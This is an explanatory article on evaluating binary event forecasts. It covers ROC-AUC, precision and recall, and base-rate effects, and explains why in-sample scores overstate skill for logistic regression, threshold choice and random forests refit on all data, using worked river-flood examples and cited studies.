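# Why classification scores overstate forecasting skill when a model is refit on all its data, and how rolling-origin validation corrects this

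## What do ROC-AUC, precision and recall measure, and what is an in-sample score?

A binary event forecast is an estimate, made on a known date, of whether something will happen within a stated period, such as rain tomorrow, a flood next month, or a borrower's default within a year. People who build statistical models for such forecasts fit them to past cases with known outcomes, and often describe the fitted model by its ROC-AUC, precision and recall.

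ROC-AUC, precision and recall scores measure how well a model forecasts only if they come from cases later than those used to fit it. Scores from the fitting cases measure how closely the model matches the data it was fitted to. Modellers can easily overlook this difference when they refit the chosen model on all their data, because no unused cases then remain.

### The setting

Every observation in a forecasting problem has a date. The forecast origin is the date on which the forecaster makes the forecast, and the horizon is the time from the origin to the end of the period being forecast. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes the origin as the last known data point, from which the forecasting begins. The predictors may include only information on record by that date. The outcome is yes or no. The model turns the predictors into a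 score, often a probability, and a higher score indicates that the event is more likely.

Suppose that on the last day of each month, a model scores the chance that a river will flood in the following month. The horizon is one month, and the river authority raises an alarm when the score is above 0.5.

| Month forecast | Score | Flood? | Alarm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.20 | no | no | correct negative |
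| February | 0.30 | no | no | correct negative |
| March | 0.70 | yes | yes | hit |
| April | 0.80 | yes | yes | hit |
| May | 0.60 | no | yes | false alarm |
| June | 0.10 | no | no | correct negative |
| July | 0.40 | no | no | correct negative |
| August | 0.40 | yes | no | miss |
| September | 0.55 | yes | yes | hit |
| October | 0.65 | no | yes | false alarm |

The base rate, the share of observations in which the event occurs, is 4 in 10.

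### Threshold, precision and recall

The model raises an alarm when its score exceeds the threshold of 0.5. Lieli and Hsu (2019), in *Using the area under an estimated ROC curve...*, note that when a correct prediction carries a smaller loss than a wrong one, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to predict the event whenever its probability exceeds a threshold that depends only on those losses.

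Once there is a threshold, each observation falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion table:

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 hits | 2 false alarms |
| No alarm | 1 miss | 4 correct negatives |

Precision is the share of alarms that were followed by an event (3 of 5, or 0.60). Recall is the share of events that were preceded by an alarm (3 of 4, or 0.75). The false-positive rate is the share of non-events for which the model raised an alarm (2 of 6, or 0.33).

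Meteorologists use other names, two of which are easy to confuse. In *Forecast verification*, a reference site by and for weather forecasters, the "false alarm rate" is the false-positive rate and the "false alarm ratio" is one minus precision. The site's example is a made-up year of daily rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct negatives, which gives a false alarm rate of 0.15 and a false alarm ratio of 0.32.

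All these figures depend on the threshold. If the river authority lowers it to 0.35, the model catches every flood but also raises false alarms in three quiet months. Recall rises to 1, precision falls to 4/7 (0.57) and the false-positive rate rises to 0.50. At a threshold of 0.68, only March and April trigger alarms, which gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.50. A precision or recall figure therefore means little without the other one and the threshold. Raising an alarm every month would give a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, here 0.40, so the model's precision of 0.60 should be judged against 0.40.

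### ROC-AUC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counted as half.

That second description gives an easy way to compute it by hand, and SAS's *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, part of the manual for a widely used statistics package, sets out the same procedure. Pair every event with every non-event. Give each pair 1 if the event has the higher score, one half for a tie and 0 otherwise, and then take the average. Four floods and six quiet months make 24 pairs:

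- March and April outscore all six quiet months, for 12 points.
- September outscores four of them and falls below May and October, for 4 points.
- August outscores three and ties with July, for 3.5 points.

The total is 19.5, and 19.5/24 is 0.81.

A constant forecast gives every case the same score, so its ROC-AUC is 0.5. A score unrelated to the outcome also has an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every positive case above every negative case has a ROC-AUC of 1. Lieli and Hsu remark that beating 0.5 is as low a bar as one can set for a prediction model.

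ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a good ROC-AUC even if its probabilities are badly wrong and it never triggers an alarm. For example, halving every score in the flood table would leave ROC-AUC at 0.81, but the scores would be far too low as probabilities and no month would pass the 0.5 threshold.

A ROC-AUC score should also be reported with its forecast horizon. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives ROC scores for forecasts of unusually low temperatures (the lowest third) in Europe. The score was 0.859 for days 5 to 11 ahead and 0.593 for days 19 to 32.

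### How precision depends on the base rate

Recall looks only at events and the false-positive rate only at non-events, so neither changes when events merely become rarer. Precision mixes the two groups. Let r be recall, f the false-positive rate, p the base rate and N the number of observations. There are Np events, of which the model catches rNp. There are N(1 − p) non-events, and fN(1 − p) of them produce false alarms. Precision is hits divided by all alarms, and N cancels:

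precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive the same formula from Bayes' theorem. For the flood table it gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60, as the direct count did. Now hold recall at 0.75 and the false-positive rate at one third, and let floods become rarer:

| Base rate | Floods in 10,000 months | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
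|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 750 | 3,000 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 75 | 3,300 | 0.02 |

The model separates floods from quiet months equally well in every row. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, points out that precision falls towards zero as events become rarer, for any false-positive rate above zero. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a system that catches every event and has a false-positive rate of only 1%. When there is one event per hundred non-events, half of its alarms are false.

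Williams also checked the formula on simulated data. He trained a classifier, measured its precision at each level of recall on 5,000 events and 5,000 non-events, and used the formula to predict the precision-recall curve for a test set of 500 events and 5,000 non-events. The prediction agreed well with the curve he then measured on that set.

A test set with a higher share of events than the real world therefore overstates precision. Such test sets are common because events are scarce and people who assemble test sets tend to collect them. Brabec and colleagues recommend estimating recall and the false-positive rate on the test data that best measure them, then putting the real base rate into the formula. One of their hypothetical classifiers has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.001. Its precision is 0.86 when one case in a hundred is an event and 0.06 when one in ten thousand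 is.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of events and non-events change, and that each still looks the way it did before. This assumption can fail for dated observations. A wetter decade, for example, may bring more floods and also make the months without floods look more like flood months, which would raise the false-positive rate too. The correction is also less reliable with small samples. Brabec and colleagues prove that if the estimates of recall and the false-positive rate are each within, say, 20% of their own value, the resulting precision is off by at most 0.20 at any base rate. Four floods are far too few to give that accuracy, since one more miss would have cut recall from 0.75 to 0.50.

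Researchers disagree about which summary suits rare events. Brabec and colleagues consider ROC-AUC usually unsuitable when events are very rare, since much of the area can come from false-positive rates too high for any user to tolerate. They suggest considering the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall, but show that a change in the base rate can reverse how this area ranks two models. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the widespread belief that the precision-recall area is generally better for rare events, and warn that this area can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where events are more frequent. Someone who has to act on alarms can largely avoid the dispute by asking for precision and recall at the threshold in use, together with the base rate.

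### Skill and reference forecasts

A raw score mixes the quality of the forecaster with the difficulty of the task. Skill separates them. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather-forecasting specialists, defines it as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, such as random chance, persistence (the last observed state continues) or climatology (the long-run average). The usual formula is

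skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

so 0 means no improvement on the reference and 1 means perfection.

The rain forecasts above were right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. But forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right on the 260 dry days, or 71%. The skill relative to that reference is (304 − 260) / (365 − 260), or 0.42. *Forecast verification* gives the same forecasts a skill of 0.61 relative to random chance.

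A model's skill depends on the metric as much as on the reference. With 0.5 as the reference for ROC-AUC, the skill formula becomes 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0.625 for the flood model. Skill is much lower, at 0.26, when measured with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The flood model's Brier score is 0.1775, the reference (a constant forecast of 0.40) scores 0.24, and a perfect score is 0.

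*Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, a paper on weather forecasting, reports general agreement that forecasts should be compared with the most accurate naive method. For the river, one candidate is persistence, which predicts a flood if there was one the month before. From February to October, that rule scores two hits, two false alarms and two misses, so its precision and recall are both 0.50. Over the same nine months, the model's precision is 0.60 and its recall is 0.75. The model still does better, but by less than a comparison with the base rate would suggest, and nine months are too few to be conclusive. Hewamalage and colleagues explain why such simple benchmarks are essential. If a series is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise, repeating the last value is the best possible forecast, and any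 complex method that appears to beat it does so by luck.

The no-skill reference of 0.5 for ROC-AUC can mislead when the data combine groups with different base rates. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined two islands where nothing about the weather could be predicted beyond each island's climate. They drew random forecasts from each climate and pooled the results. The measured skill should have been zero, but it rose as the two climates grew apart.

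In a simpler version, an event occurs on 80% of days on one island and 20% on the other, and a forecaster always issues those two percentages. Over an equal number of days from each island, the pooled ROC-AUC is 0.80, but on either island alone it is 0.5. Seasons can have the same effect. A flood model that captures only that winters are wet may have a respectable ROC-AUC over a whole year, so the proper reference is each season's base rate.

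### In-sample and out-of-sample scores

Modellers usually fit a model's parameters on one part of their data (the training data), compare candidate models and settings on a second part (the validation data), and score the final choice on a third (the test data). If the test data cover the most recent stretch of time and are kept out of all fitting and model choice, that stretch is a held-out period.

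An in-sample score is a metric computed on the observations used to fit the model. SAS's *What Are Statistics of Fit?* calls an evaluation in-sample when the full range of data is used both to fit the model and to evaluate it. An out-of-sample score is computed on observations that were not used to fit or choose the model. Forecasters, including Hewamalage and colleagues, often use "out-of-sample" for validation data too. The stricter definition is safer, because a modeller who picks the candidate with the best validation score has used the validation data to choose the model.

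The flood model's ROC-AUC of 0.81 is an in-sample score if the modeller fitted the model on the ten months in the table, and an out-of-sample score if the modeller fitted it on earlier years without consulting those months. The calculation is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which kind of score it is from the number alone.

Some software also reports in-sample scores by default. The logistic regression procedure in SAS draws its ROC curve from fitted probabilities for the observations used to fit the model, unless the user chooses cross-validated probabilities. An influential 2012 paper by Schularick and Taylor on predicting financial crises reported an in-sample ROC-AUC of 0.717 (standard error 0.0349) and compared it with 0.5. Lieli and Hsu, who cite the paper, object that this comparison can be very misleading, because fitting a model tends to raise its in-sample ROC-AUC even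 when the predictors carry no information.

An in-sample score is useful for describing fit, and a poor one is a sign that the model has missed even the patterns in its own data. But the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warns that the errors left after fitting are not a reliable guide to the size of true forecast errors, and that only new data can show how accurate a model is. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) holds that a method should ideally be evaluated in the situation in which people will use it. The river authority will always use the model on the last day of a month, before the next month begins, so it needs to know how well the model will do on future dates.

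## Why does a model score better on the data it was fitted to, and by how much?

Past outcomes reflect both pattern and chance. Fitting adjusts a model to both, because nothing in the data distinguishes them, but the adjustment to chance helps only on the observations used for fitting. A model therefore usually scores higher on the data it was fitted to than on new data from the same source. Statisticians call this difference optimism.

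Suppose 100 observations include ten events, with the labels assigned at random so that the predictors are unrelated to the outcome. The model stores all 100. To forecast a case, it finds the stored observation with the most similar predictors and repeats that observation's outcome, as a score of 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event. When the modeller tests the model on the stored observations, each one matches itself (provided no two have the same predictors), so every event gets 1 and every non-event gets 0.

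Now suppose 1,000 new observations arrive, 100 of them events. The closest stored observation is an event about 10% of the time, whether or not the new observation is one. So the model raises about 10 alarms among the 100 events and 90 among the 900 non-events.

| | The 100 stored observations | 1,000 new observations |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 1 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.10 |

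When a model gives only two scores, its ROC-AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. Both rates are 0.10 on the new data, so the ROC-AUC is 0.5. The optimism is 0.50 for ROC-AUC and 0.90 for precision and recall, which is about as large as it can get. At the other extreme, a model that someone wrote down before seeing any of the data has no optimism on average.

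### How each outcome pulls on its own fitted value

Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, worked out where a model falls between these extremes. He dealt with measures of error, for which lower is better, so optimism there is the error on new data minus the in-sample error. He kept the predictors of the n observations as they were and imagined drawing a fresh set of outcomes with the same probabilities. For squared error, the result is

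expected optimism = (2/n) × [cov(ŷ₁, y₁) + cov(ŷ₂, y₂) + … + cov(ŷₙ, yₙ)]

Here yᵢ is the outcome of observation i (1 for an event, 0 for a non-event) and ŷᵢ is the value the fitted model gives it. The covariance, cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ), measures how much the two would move together over repeated draws of the outcomes, with the model refitted to each draw. Dividing the sum by n gives an average per observation.

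The 2 comes from expanding the squared error (y − ŷ)², which contains the term −2yŷ. In-sample, the outcome y helped to determine ŷ, so their product is larger on average than if they were unrelated, by exactly their covariance. A new outcome had no influence on ŷ, so its covariance with ŷ is zero. The other terms have the same average in the in-sample and new-data errors, so they cancel in the difference between the two.

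We can check the formula on the memorising model. Its fitted value is the outcome itself, so each covariance equals the variance of the outcome, which is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the formula gives an optimism of 0.18. A direct calculation gives the same result, because the in-sample error is 0 and a new outcome differs from the stored one with probability 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18.

For a linear model, the covariances reduce to a count of parameters. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all n outcomes, with weights that depend only on the predictors:

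ŷᵢ = hᵢ₁y₁ + hᵢ₂y₂ + … + hᵢₙyₙ

If the outcomes are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², only the outcome's own term contributes to the covariance, which becomes hᵢᵢσ². In least-squares fitting with d parameters, the own weights h₁₁, h₂₂ and so on always add up to d. The covariances therefore sum to dσ², and

expected optimism = 2dσ²/n

In a linear model, each extra parameter adds the same amount to the gap between the error on the fitted data and the expected error on new data, and doubling the number of observations halves that gap. With as many parameters as observations, each observation has a weight of 1 in its own fitted value, so the model memorises the data.

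Expected optimism is an average over many possible data sets, and the optimism in any one of them can be far from it. A review article, *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), fits a curve with five parameters to 20 simulated points whose noise has variance 2. The formula gives an expected optimism of 2 × 5 × 2/20, or 1.0. In the one data set the article shows, the in-sample error was 1.99 and the true error 2.40, a difference of 0.41.

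When forecasts are yes or no, squared error is the share of wrong forecasts, so the covariance formula also applies to error rates. Efron applied it to a professional football player's 100 field-goal attempts, using a two-parameter model that predicted success from distance. The model got 31 kicks wrong, and he estimated the optimism at 0.012, small enough to ignore. With a random 20 of those kicks, the estimate rose to 0.066. He also simulated 100 data sets of 20 observations each and fitted a model with three coefficients. The in-sample error rate averaged 0.254, while the true error rate averaged 0.342. The in-sample rate was too low in 80% of the data sets.

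His simulation also showed a limit of any such correction. The estimated optimism was close to right on average, but it tended to be low in the data sets where the actual optimism was high (the correlation was −0.84). Adding it to the in-sample error removes the average bias, but the modeller still knows little about how far the optimism in their own data set is from the average.

In practice, 2dσ²/n is a low estimate for two further reasons. First, new forecasts usually come with new predictor values, and errors are larger where those values are unlike any in the data. For ordinary least squares with normally distributed data, *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* cites a result of Rosset and Tibshirani that replaces the factor 2 with 2 + (d + 1)/(n − d − 1), which is 2.43 with 20 observations and five parameters. Second, the parameter count d can be too small for models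 other than linear ones. In the same article's simulations of anaemia among 200 transplant patients, a logistic regression with 17 coefficients had the optimism expected from about 23.

The results above do not apply directly to ROC-AUC. The earlier error measures average a separate score for each observation, so the optimism splits into one covariance per observation. ROC-AUC instead scores pairs made up of one event and one non-event. Whether a pair counts as a success depends on both fitted scores, and changing one observation's outcome removes it from all its old pairs and places it in new ones.

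### The excess in ROC-AUC for logistic regression

Logistic regression is the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. It multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts this linear score into a probability. Copas and Corbett (2002), in *Overestimation of the receiver operating characteristic curve for logistic regression*, worked out how much its in-sample ROC-AUC overstates performance on future cases. The full derivation is in a doctoral thesis by Corbett (2001), *Accuracy of Logistic Models and Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*. Like Efron, he kept the predictors fixed and compared the ROC curve for the observed outcomes with the one the same scores would get on fresh outcomes. The simplest version of the result is

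excess in ROC-AUC ≈ (m − 2) / (n p(1 − p)) × D

where m is the number of coefficients including the intercept, n the number of observations and p the base rate. D is an average density of the linear score, that is, a measure of how tightly the observations crowd together on the scale of the score. The average gives most weight to observations whose probability is near one half.

The density of scores matters because errors in the coefficients shift every score a little, and a small shift can reverse the order of two observations only if their scores were nearly equal. When many observations have nearly equal scores, fitting can put many close pairs in the right order by chance.

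The m − 2 is there because ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Changing the intercept shifts all scores equally, and multiplying all the other coefficients by the same positive number stretches the scale, but neither changes the order. Two of the m degrees of freedom therefore have no effect on ROC-AUC. With a single predictor, m is 2 and the excess is zero, provided the coefficient has the correct sign. For example, a river model that uses only last month's rainfall ranks the months by rainfall whatever the size of its coefficient. Each further predictor adds a relative weight that the fitting procedure can tune to chance patterns.

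More observations make the estimated weights more precise, so the excess in the score on the fitted data shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rare events, n p(1 − p) is close to the number of events, so a long record with few events does little to reduce this excess.

Corbett tried the formula on two medical data sets. One covered 872 people, roughly half with melanoma, a skin cancer, and half healthy controls. The other recorded whether 187 women responded to surgery for breast cancer, and 47 did. He compared his estimates with those from leave-one-out validation, which leaves out each observation in turn, refits the model to the rest, and scores the omitted observation.

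| | Melanoma | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Observations (n) | 872 | 187 |
| Coefficients (m) | 15 | 5 |
| In-sample ROC-AUC | 0.737 | 0.711 |
| Estimated excess | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| ROC-AUC after correction | 0.718 | 0.681 |
| Leave-one-out ROC-AUC | 0.7145 | 0.664 |

The breast cancer model has a larger excess than the melanoma model, even though it has a third as many coefficients. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first factor of the formula, which is 3/35, or 0.086, for breast cancer and 13/218, or 0.060, for melanoma. The densities implied by the estimates are similar, at about 0.36 for breast cancer and 0.32 for melanoma.

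An AUC of 0.5 means no skill, so an excess of 0.03 is more significant than it looks beside 0.711. Removing the excess lowers the breast cancer model's skill, measured as 2 × AUC − 1, from 0.422 to 0.362, so the in-sample figure overstates its skill by about 16%. Corbett also found that the excess in recall was greatest at the left of the ROC curve, where false-positive rates are low, as forecasters of rare events need them to be.

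Corbett's three checks agree well for melanoma. Leave-one-out validation gave an excess of 0.0225, and a simulation that generated new outcomes from the fitted model gave 0.0197. For breast cancer, the simulation gave 0.030 but leave-one-out gave 0.047. Corbett attributed this gap to the small sample, in which the ROC curve has a few large steps and its area depends on how it is measured. Leave-one-out also tends to understate the model's performance slightly, because removing an event lowers the share of events among the remaining observations, so the refitted model gives the removed event a slightly low score. The true excess may well be nearer 0.030 than 0.047, but 187 patients are too few to tell.

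The short formula is exact only if the predictors follow a normal distribution, and most of the melanoma predictors were categories such as hair colour. It still worked in all of Corbett's simulations. It also assumes that outcomes are independent and that the future resembles the past.

With those reservations, the approximation gives a rough idea of the excess to expect elsewhere. Suppose the river authority has 20 years of monthly records with floods in 10% of months, and that D is 0.35, as in the medical examples. The excess would be about 0.05 with four predictors and about 0.15 with ten, although the approximation is less reliable for ten predictors with only 24 floods. Ten times as many months would cut these figures to 0.005 and 0.015. Months in the same wet spell carry less information than independent ones, so the real excess would probably be larger.

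In large samples, the random error in a ROC-AUC estimate is larger than the optimism, because random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and optimism in proportion to 1/n. Unlike random error, which can raise or lower the score, optimism nearly always raises it.

### Testing an in-sample ROC-AUC against 0.5

The approximation fails when the predictors carry no information. All the true linear scores are then equal, so every pair is a close pair and D grows without limit. A researcher has to rule out this situation when testing whether a model's ROC-AUC is significantly above 0.5. Lieli and Hsu, whose objection to such a test in a study of financial crises came up earlier, worked out what goes wrong.

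The usual test treats the score as fixed in advance. The ROC-AUC of a worthless score then follows a normal distribution around 0.5, and only 5% of worthless scores should have one above the 5% critical value.

Fitting changes this even with one predictor. Suppose that rainfall is unrelated to floods and that ranking the months by rainfall gives a ROC-AUC of 0.46 in one sample. Ranking them in reverse gives 0.54. The regression will almost always estimate a negative coefficient in such a sample, which reverses the ranking, so the modeller reports 0.54. If the original ranking had given 0.54, the coefficient would have been positive and the modeller would have reported the same score. Results that should have fallen below 0.5 therefore end up above it, and the test rejects twice as often as it should. The formula gives zero for a single predictor on the assumption that the coefficient has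 the correct sign, but there is no correct sign when the predictor is unrelated to the outcome.

Several predictors give the regression more ways to line up with chance. Lieli and Hsu drew 10,000 samples for each of many settings in which predictors and outcomes were unrelated, and counted how often a test at the 5% level found skill. These are the results for independent, normally distributed predictors and a base rate of one half:

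| Predictors | 100 observations | 5,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 42% | 43% |
| 10 | 98% | 98% |

A model with ten useless predictors almost always passes the test for skill. More data does not help, because the model's excess score shrinks no faster than the standard error the test compares it with.

The crisis model's in-sample ROC-AUC is about six reported standard errors above 0.5, so the model may well have real skill. But the normal distribution does not show how surprising that score would be for a useless model with the same number of coefficients, and Lieli and Hsu think the reported standard error is probably too small.

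They offer two remedies. The first is to fit the model on one part of the data and test it on another, which makes the usual test valid again but somewhat reduces its power to detect real skill. The second is to use the correct distribution for in-sample tests, which they derived for yes-or-no predictors, but it becomes unwieldy with more than two. The direction of the error depends on the question. Demler and colleagues, whose work they discuss, found that when predictors are added to a model that already has skill, the standard test comparing the two ROC-AUCs is too conservative and often misses real improvements.

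### Choosing the threshold on the same data

Modellers often pick the threshold using the same observations on which they report precision and recall. This makes the scores too optimistic, even if they fitted nothing else.

A modeller who chose the threshold after seeing the ten-month flood table could set it at 0.68, just above October's false alarm at 0.65, and report a precision of 1 instead of 0.60. But October's score could as easily have been 0.69. The threshold is fitted to chance variation in those ten months, and next year's months without floods will have different scores.

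Setting a threshold on the same data used to measure precision can greatly inflate the result, even when the score has no predictive value. Suppose each of 100 observations is an event with probability 0.10, regardless of its score, and the modeller sets the threshold just below the highest-scoring event. If that event ranks J-th, there are J alarms and one hit, so the precision is 1/J. The average of 1/J is (0.10/0.90) × ln(10), or about 0.26. On new data, the same threshold has a precision of 0.10 on average, so the in-sample precision is on average more than two and a half times as high. The ROC-AUC of this score still averages 0.5, because nothing is fitted to compute it.

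Huang (2026), in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, studied a more sensible rule for choosing the threshold. The score is a single measurement that is higher on average for events, and the modeller picks the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the miss rate and the false-positive rate. The minimised sum is too low in-sample because the threshold was chosen on the same data. Huang proved that each of the two rates is also too low on average in large samples. In-sample recall is therefore too high, and the errors in both rates push precision up. This optimism shrinks in proportion to n to the power −2/3, so eight times as much data cuts it to a quarter, whereas the logistic regression excess would fall to an eighth.

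The usual way to reduce this bias is ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and scores each with a model fitted on the other nine. In Huang's simulations with 100 events and 100 non-events, it reduced the bias, but its estimates of the miss rate and false-positive rate had larger errors than the in-sample estimates. Each of the ten fits picks its own threshold. These thresholds vary considerably, and none is the one the modeller will use. A modest change in threshold can raise one rate and lower the other by a lot while barely changing their weighted sum.

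Choosing a threshold on the same predictions used for scoring can also inflate the scores in an otherwise careful evaluation. *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting* describes a model for an event with a base rate of 12%. The researchers discarded their in-sample scores and predicted each patient's outcome using only the parts of the model fitted without that patient. They then used those predictions both to choose the best threshold, 0.23, and to count hits and false alarms. The model was right 74% of the time, less often than a forecaster who never raised an alarm (88%). The published rates imply a precision of roughly 0.2 and a recall of roughly 0.4, and even these are probably slightly too high. Trying many models or settings and keeping the best one has the same effect on a larger scale.

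### Why flexible models can score near 1 in-sample

The memorising model forecasts from the single nearest neighbour, a method people use on real problems. Its in-sample ROC-AUC is always 1 because every observation is its own nearest neighbour. This is also true when the predictors are informative, in which case the forecasts can be good.

Suppose half of all months are high-risk, with a 90% chance of a flood, half are low-risk, with a 10% chance, and the predictors clearly distinguish the two. A new month's nearest neighbour then comes from the same group. Recall on new data is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, the false-positive rate is 0.18, and the ROC-AUC is 0.82. The best possible forecast, which gives each group its true probability, would have an ROC-AUC of 0.90. The nearest-neighbour method has a perfect in-sample score both here and with random labels, but its true ROC-AUC is 0.82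 here and 0.5 with random labels, so the in-sample score gives no information about how well the method forecasts.

Random forests behave in a similar way. A decision tree splits the observations into ever smaller groups according to their predictors, and its forecast for a new case is the share of events in the final group it falls into. A random forest averages the forecasts of hundreds of such trees, each grown on a random sample drawn with replacement from the data. Any one observation enters about 63% of these samples (Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*).

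If the trees keep splitting until each final group contains only one kind of outcome, every tree grown with a given event gives it a score of 1, and every tree grown with a given non-event gives it a score of 0. About 63% of the trees are grown with any given case, so an event's average score is at least about 0.63 and a non-event's is at most about 0.37, whatever the other trees predict. Every event therefore scores higher than every non-event, and the in-sample ROC-AUC is 1, even if the labels are random.

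Barreñada and colleagues' random forest for classifying ovarian tumours was nearly perfect on its own data, which normally suggests severe overfitting, yet it performed about as well as other models on new patients. To find out why, they mapped the probabilities that forests assign across the range of the predictors, and found spikes around individual events. Where many events lay close together, the spikes merged into a broad region of high probability, which reflected a real pattern. An isolated event produced a narrow spike, which does little harm because a new case will rarely fall within it. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) gives a related explanation, in which a forest is a weighted average over near neighbours and the averaging keeps the overfitting local to the training points.

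The team then simulated 192 scenarios, each with 1,000 training sets of 200 or 4,000 observations, and scored the forests on 100,000 new cases. In most scenarios, the median ROC-AUC on the training data was between 0.97 and 1, far above the best achievable value of 0.75 or 0.90. But on new data, the forests' ROC-AUC was typically only 0.025 below the best achievable value, with shortfalls ranging from 0 to 0.13.

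A near-perfect score was still a mild warning sign. The typical shortfall was 0.036 in scenarios with a median in-sample ROC-AUC of at least 0.99, and 0.013 in the others. Forests whose trees stopped splitting earlier generally did better on new data, and the researchers advise against fully grown trees for estimating probabilities.

Their three medical case studies show the effect of comparing models by their in-sample scores. The outcomes had three to five categories, so the researchers used an extension of ROC-AUC on which a useless model scores one divided by the number of categories.

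| Case study | Useless model | Forest, in-sample | Forest, new data | Logistic regression, in-sample | Logistic regression, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Brain injury | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Stroke | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

On the data used for fitting, the forest appears much better every time, but on new data it is only slightly better for ovarian tumours and is worse for brain injury and stroke.

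Examples from other fields show that a high in-sample score may or may not be matched by a high score on unseen data. In *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), a random forest had a perfect in-sample F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) and the best cross-validated F1, at 0.947 against 0.869 and 0.805 for two simpler classifiers. The forest for aggression on psychiatric wards had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 in-sample, but 0.60 when each patient was scored only by trees fitted without that patient. *Checking account activity and credit default risk of enterprises* (2017) reports an in-sample ROC-AUC of 0.87 for boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, and 0.79 for a random forest, but both scored 0.80 on test data.

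Changing a setting can remove the gap between in-sample and test scores without making the model much better or worse. In *Smoking Gun or Circumstantial Evidence?*, which ranked genetic variants by their likely link to disease, a forest with fully grown trees had a ROC-AUC of 0.998 in-sample and 0.687 on test data. The overfitting disappeared when the researchers required each final group to hold at least 10% of the sample, and the forests then did about as well on test data as the other methods they tried.

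Random forests also allow each observation to be scored using only trees that were not fitted to it. Each observation is left out of about a third of the trees, and averaging the predictions of those trees gives an out-of-bag prediction. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) notes that this removes the need to set data aside, though each prediction then uses far fewer trees. In *Storms prediction* (2008), the ROC curve of a storm-forecasting forest was almost perfect when the researchers scored the finished model on its own data, and much worse when they used out-of-bag predictions. Even the out-of-bag curve does not imitate a real forecast, because trees fitted without a given storm could still be fitted to later ones.

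## Which score belongs to a model that has been refit on all the data?

After testing a model on held-out months, a forecaster usually refits it on every month on record, so that it learns from more events and from the most recent data. Kumo's *refit_full*, a help page for a commercial forecasting tool, says the aim is to use "as much and as recent data as possible". Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, call refitting the most reasonable choice for a final model, assuming that more data produces better models on average. They consider this true of most but not all methods.

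The drawback of refitting a model on all the data is that any score then computed on past data is in-sample, even if the data come from the former test period.

### The same test months before and after a refit

In this invented example, the river authority has 120 months of records with 30 floods. It fits a random forest to the first 96 months, which contain 24 floods, and tests it on the last 24 months, which contain six. It then refits the forest on all 120 months and scores the same 24 months again with the same threshold.

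| Last 24 months | Before the refit | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Hits | 3 | 5 |
| Misses | 3 | 1 |
| False alarms | 4 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Kind of score | out-of-sample | in-sample |

The refit model may be somewhat better, since it was fit to a quarter more floods. But it was also fit to the outcomes of the months in the table, so the second column can't separate the two effects.

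The authority can report 0.72, 0.43 and 0.50, provided that nobody used the 24 test months to choose the model or the threshold. It should state that these are the scores of the model fitted to the first 96 months and that they also serve as estimates for the refit model. It can report 0.93, 0.83 and 0.83 only as a description of fit, labelled as in-sample.

The rolling-origin ROC-AUC of 0.72 is also imprecise. With six events and 18 non-events, its standard error is about 0.13 by the Hanley–McNeil formula, a common approximation. To test the refit model itself, the authority has to record the model's forecasts from now on and compare them with the outcomes. At three a year, collecting six more floods would take two years.

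### The score of a model and the score of a procedure

A procedure is all the steps that turn data into a model, including the choice of predictors, settings and threshold. A fitted model's score is how well it would perform on new cases, and a procedure's score is the average of those scores over all the models it would produce from different data sets of the same size.

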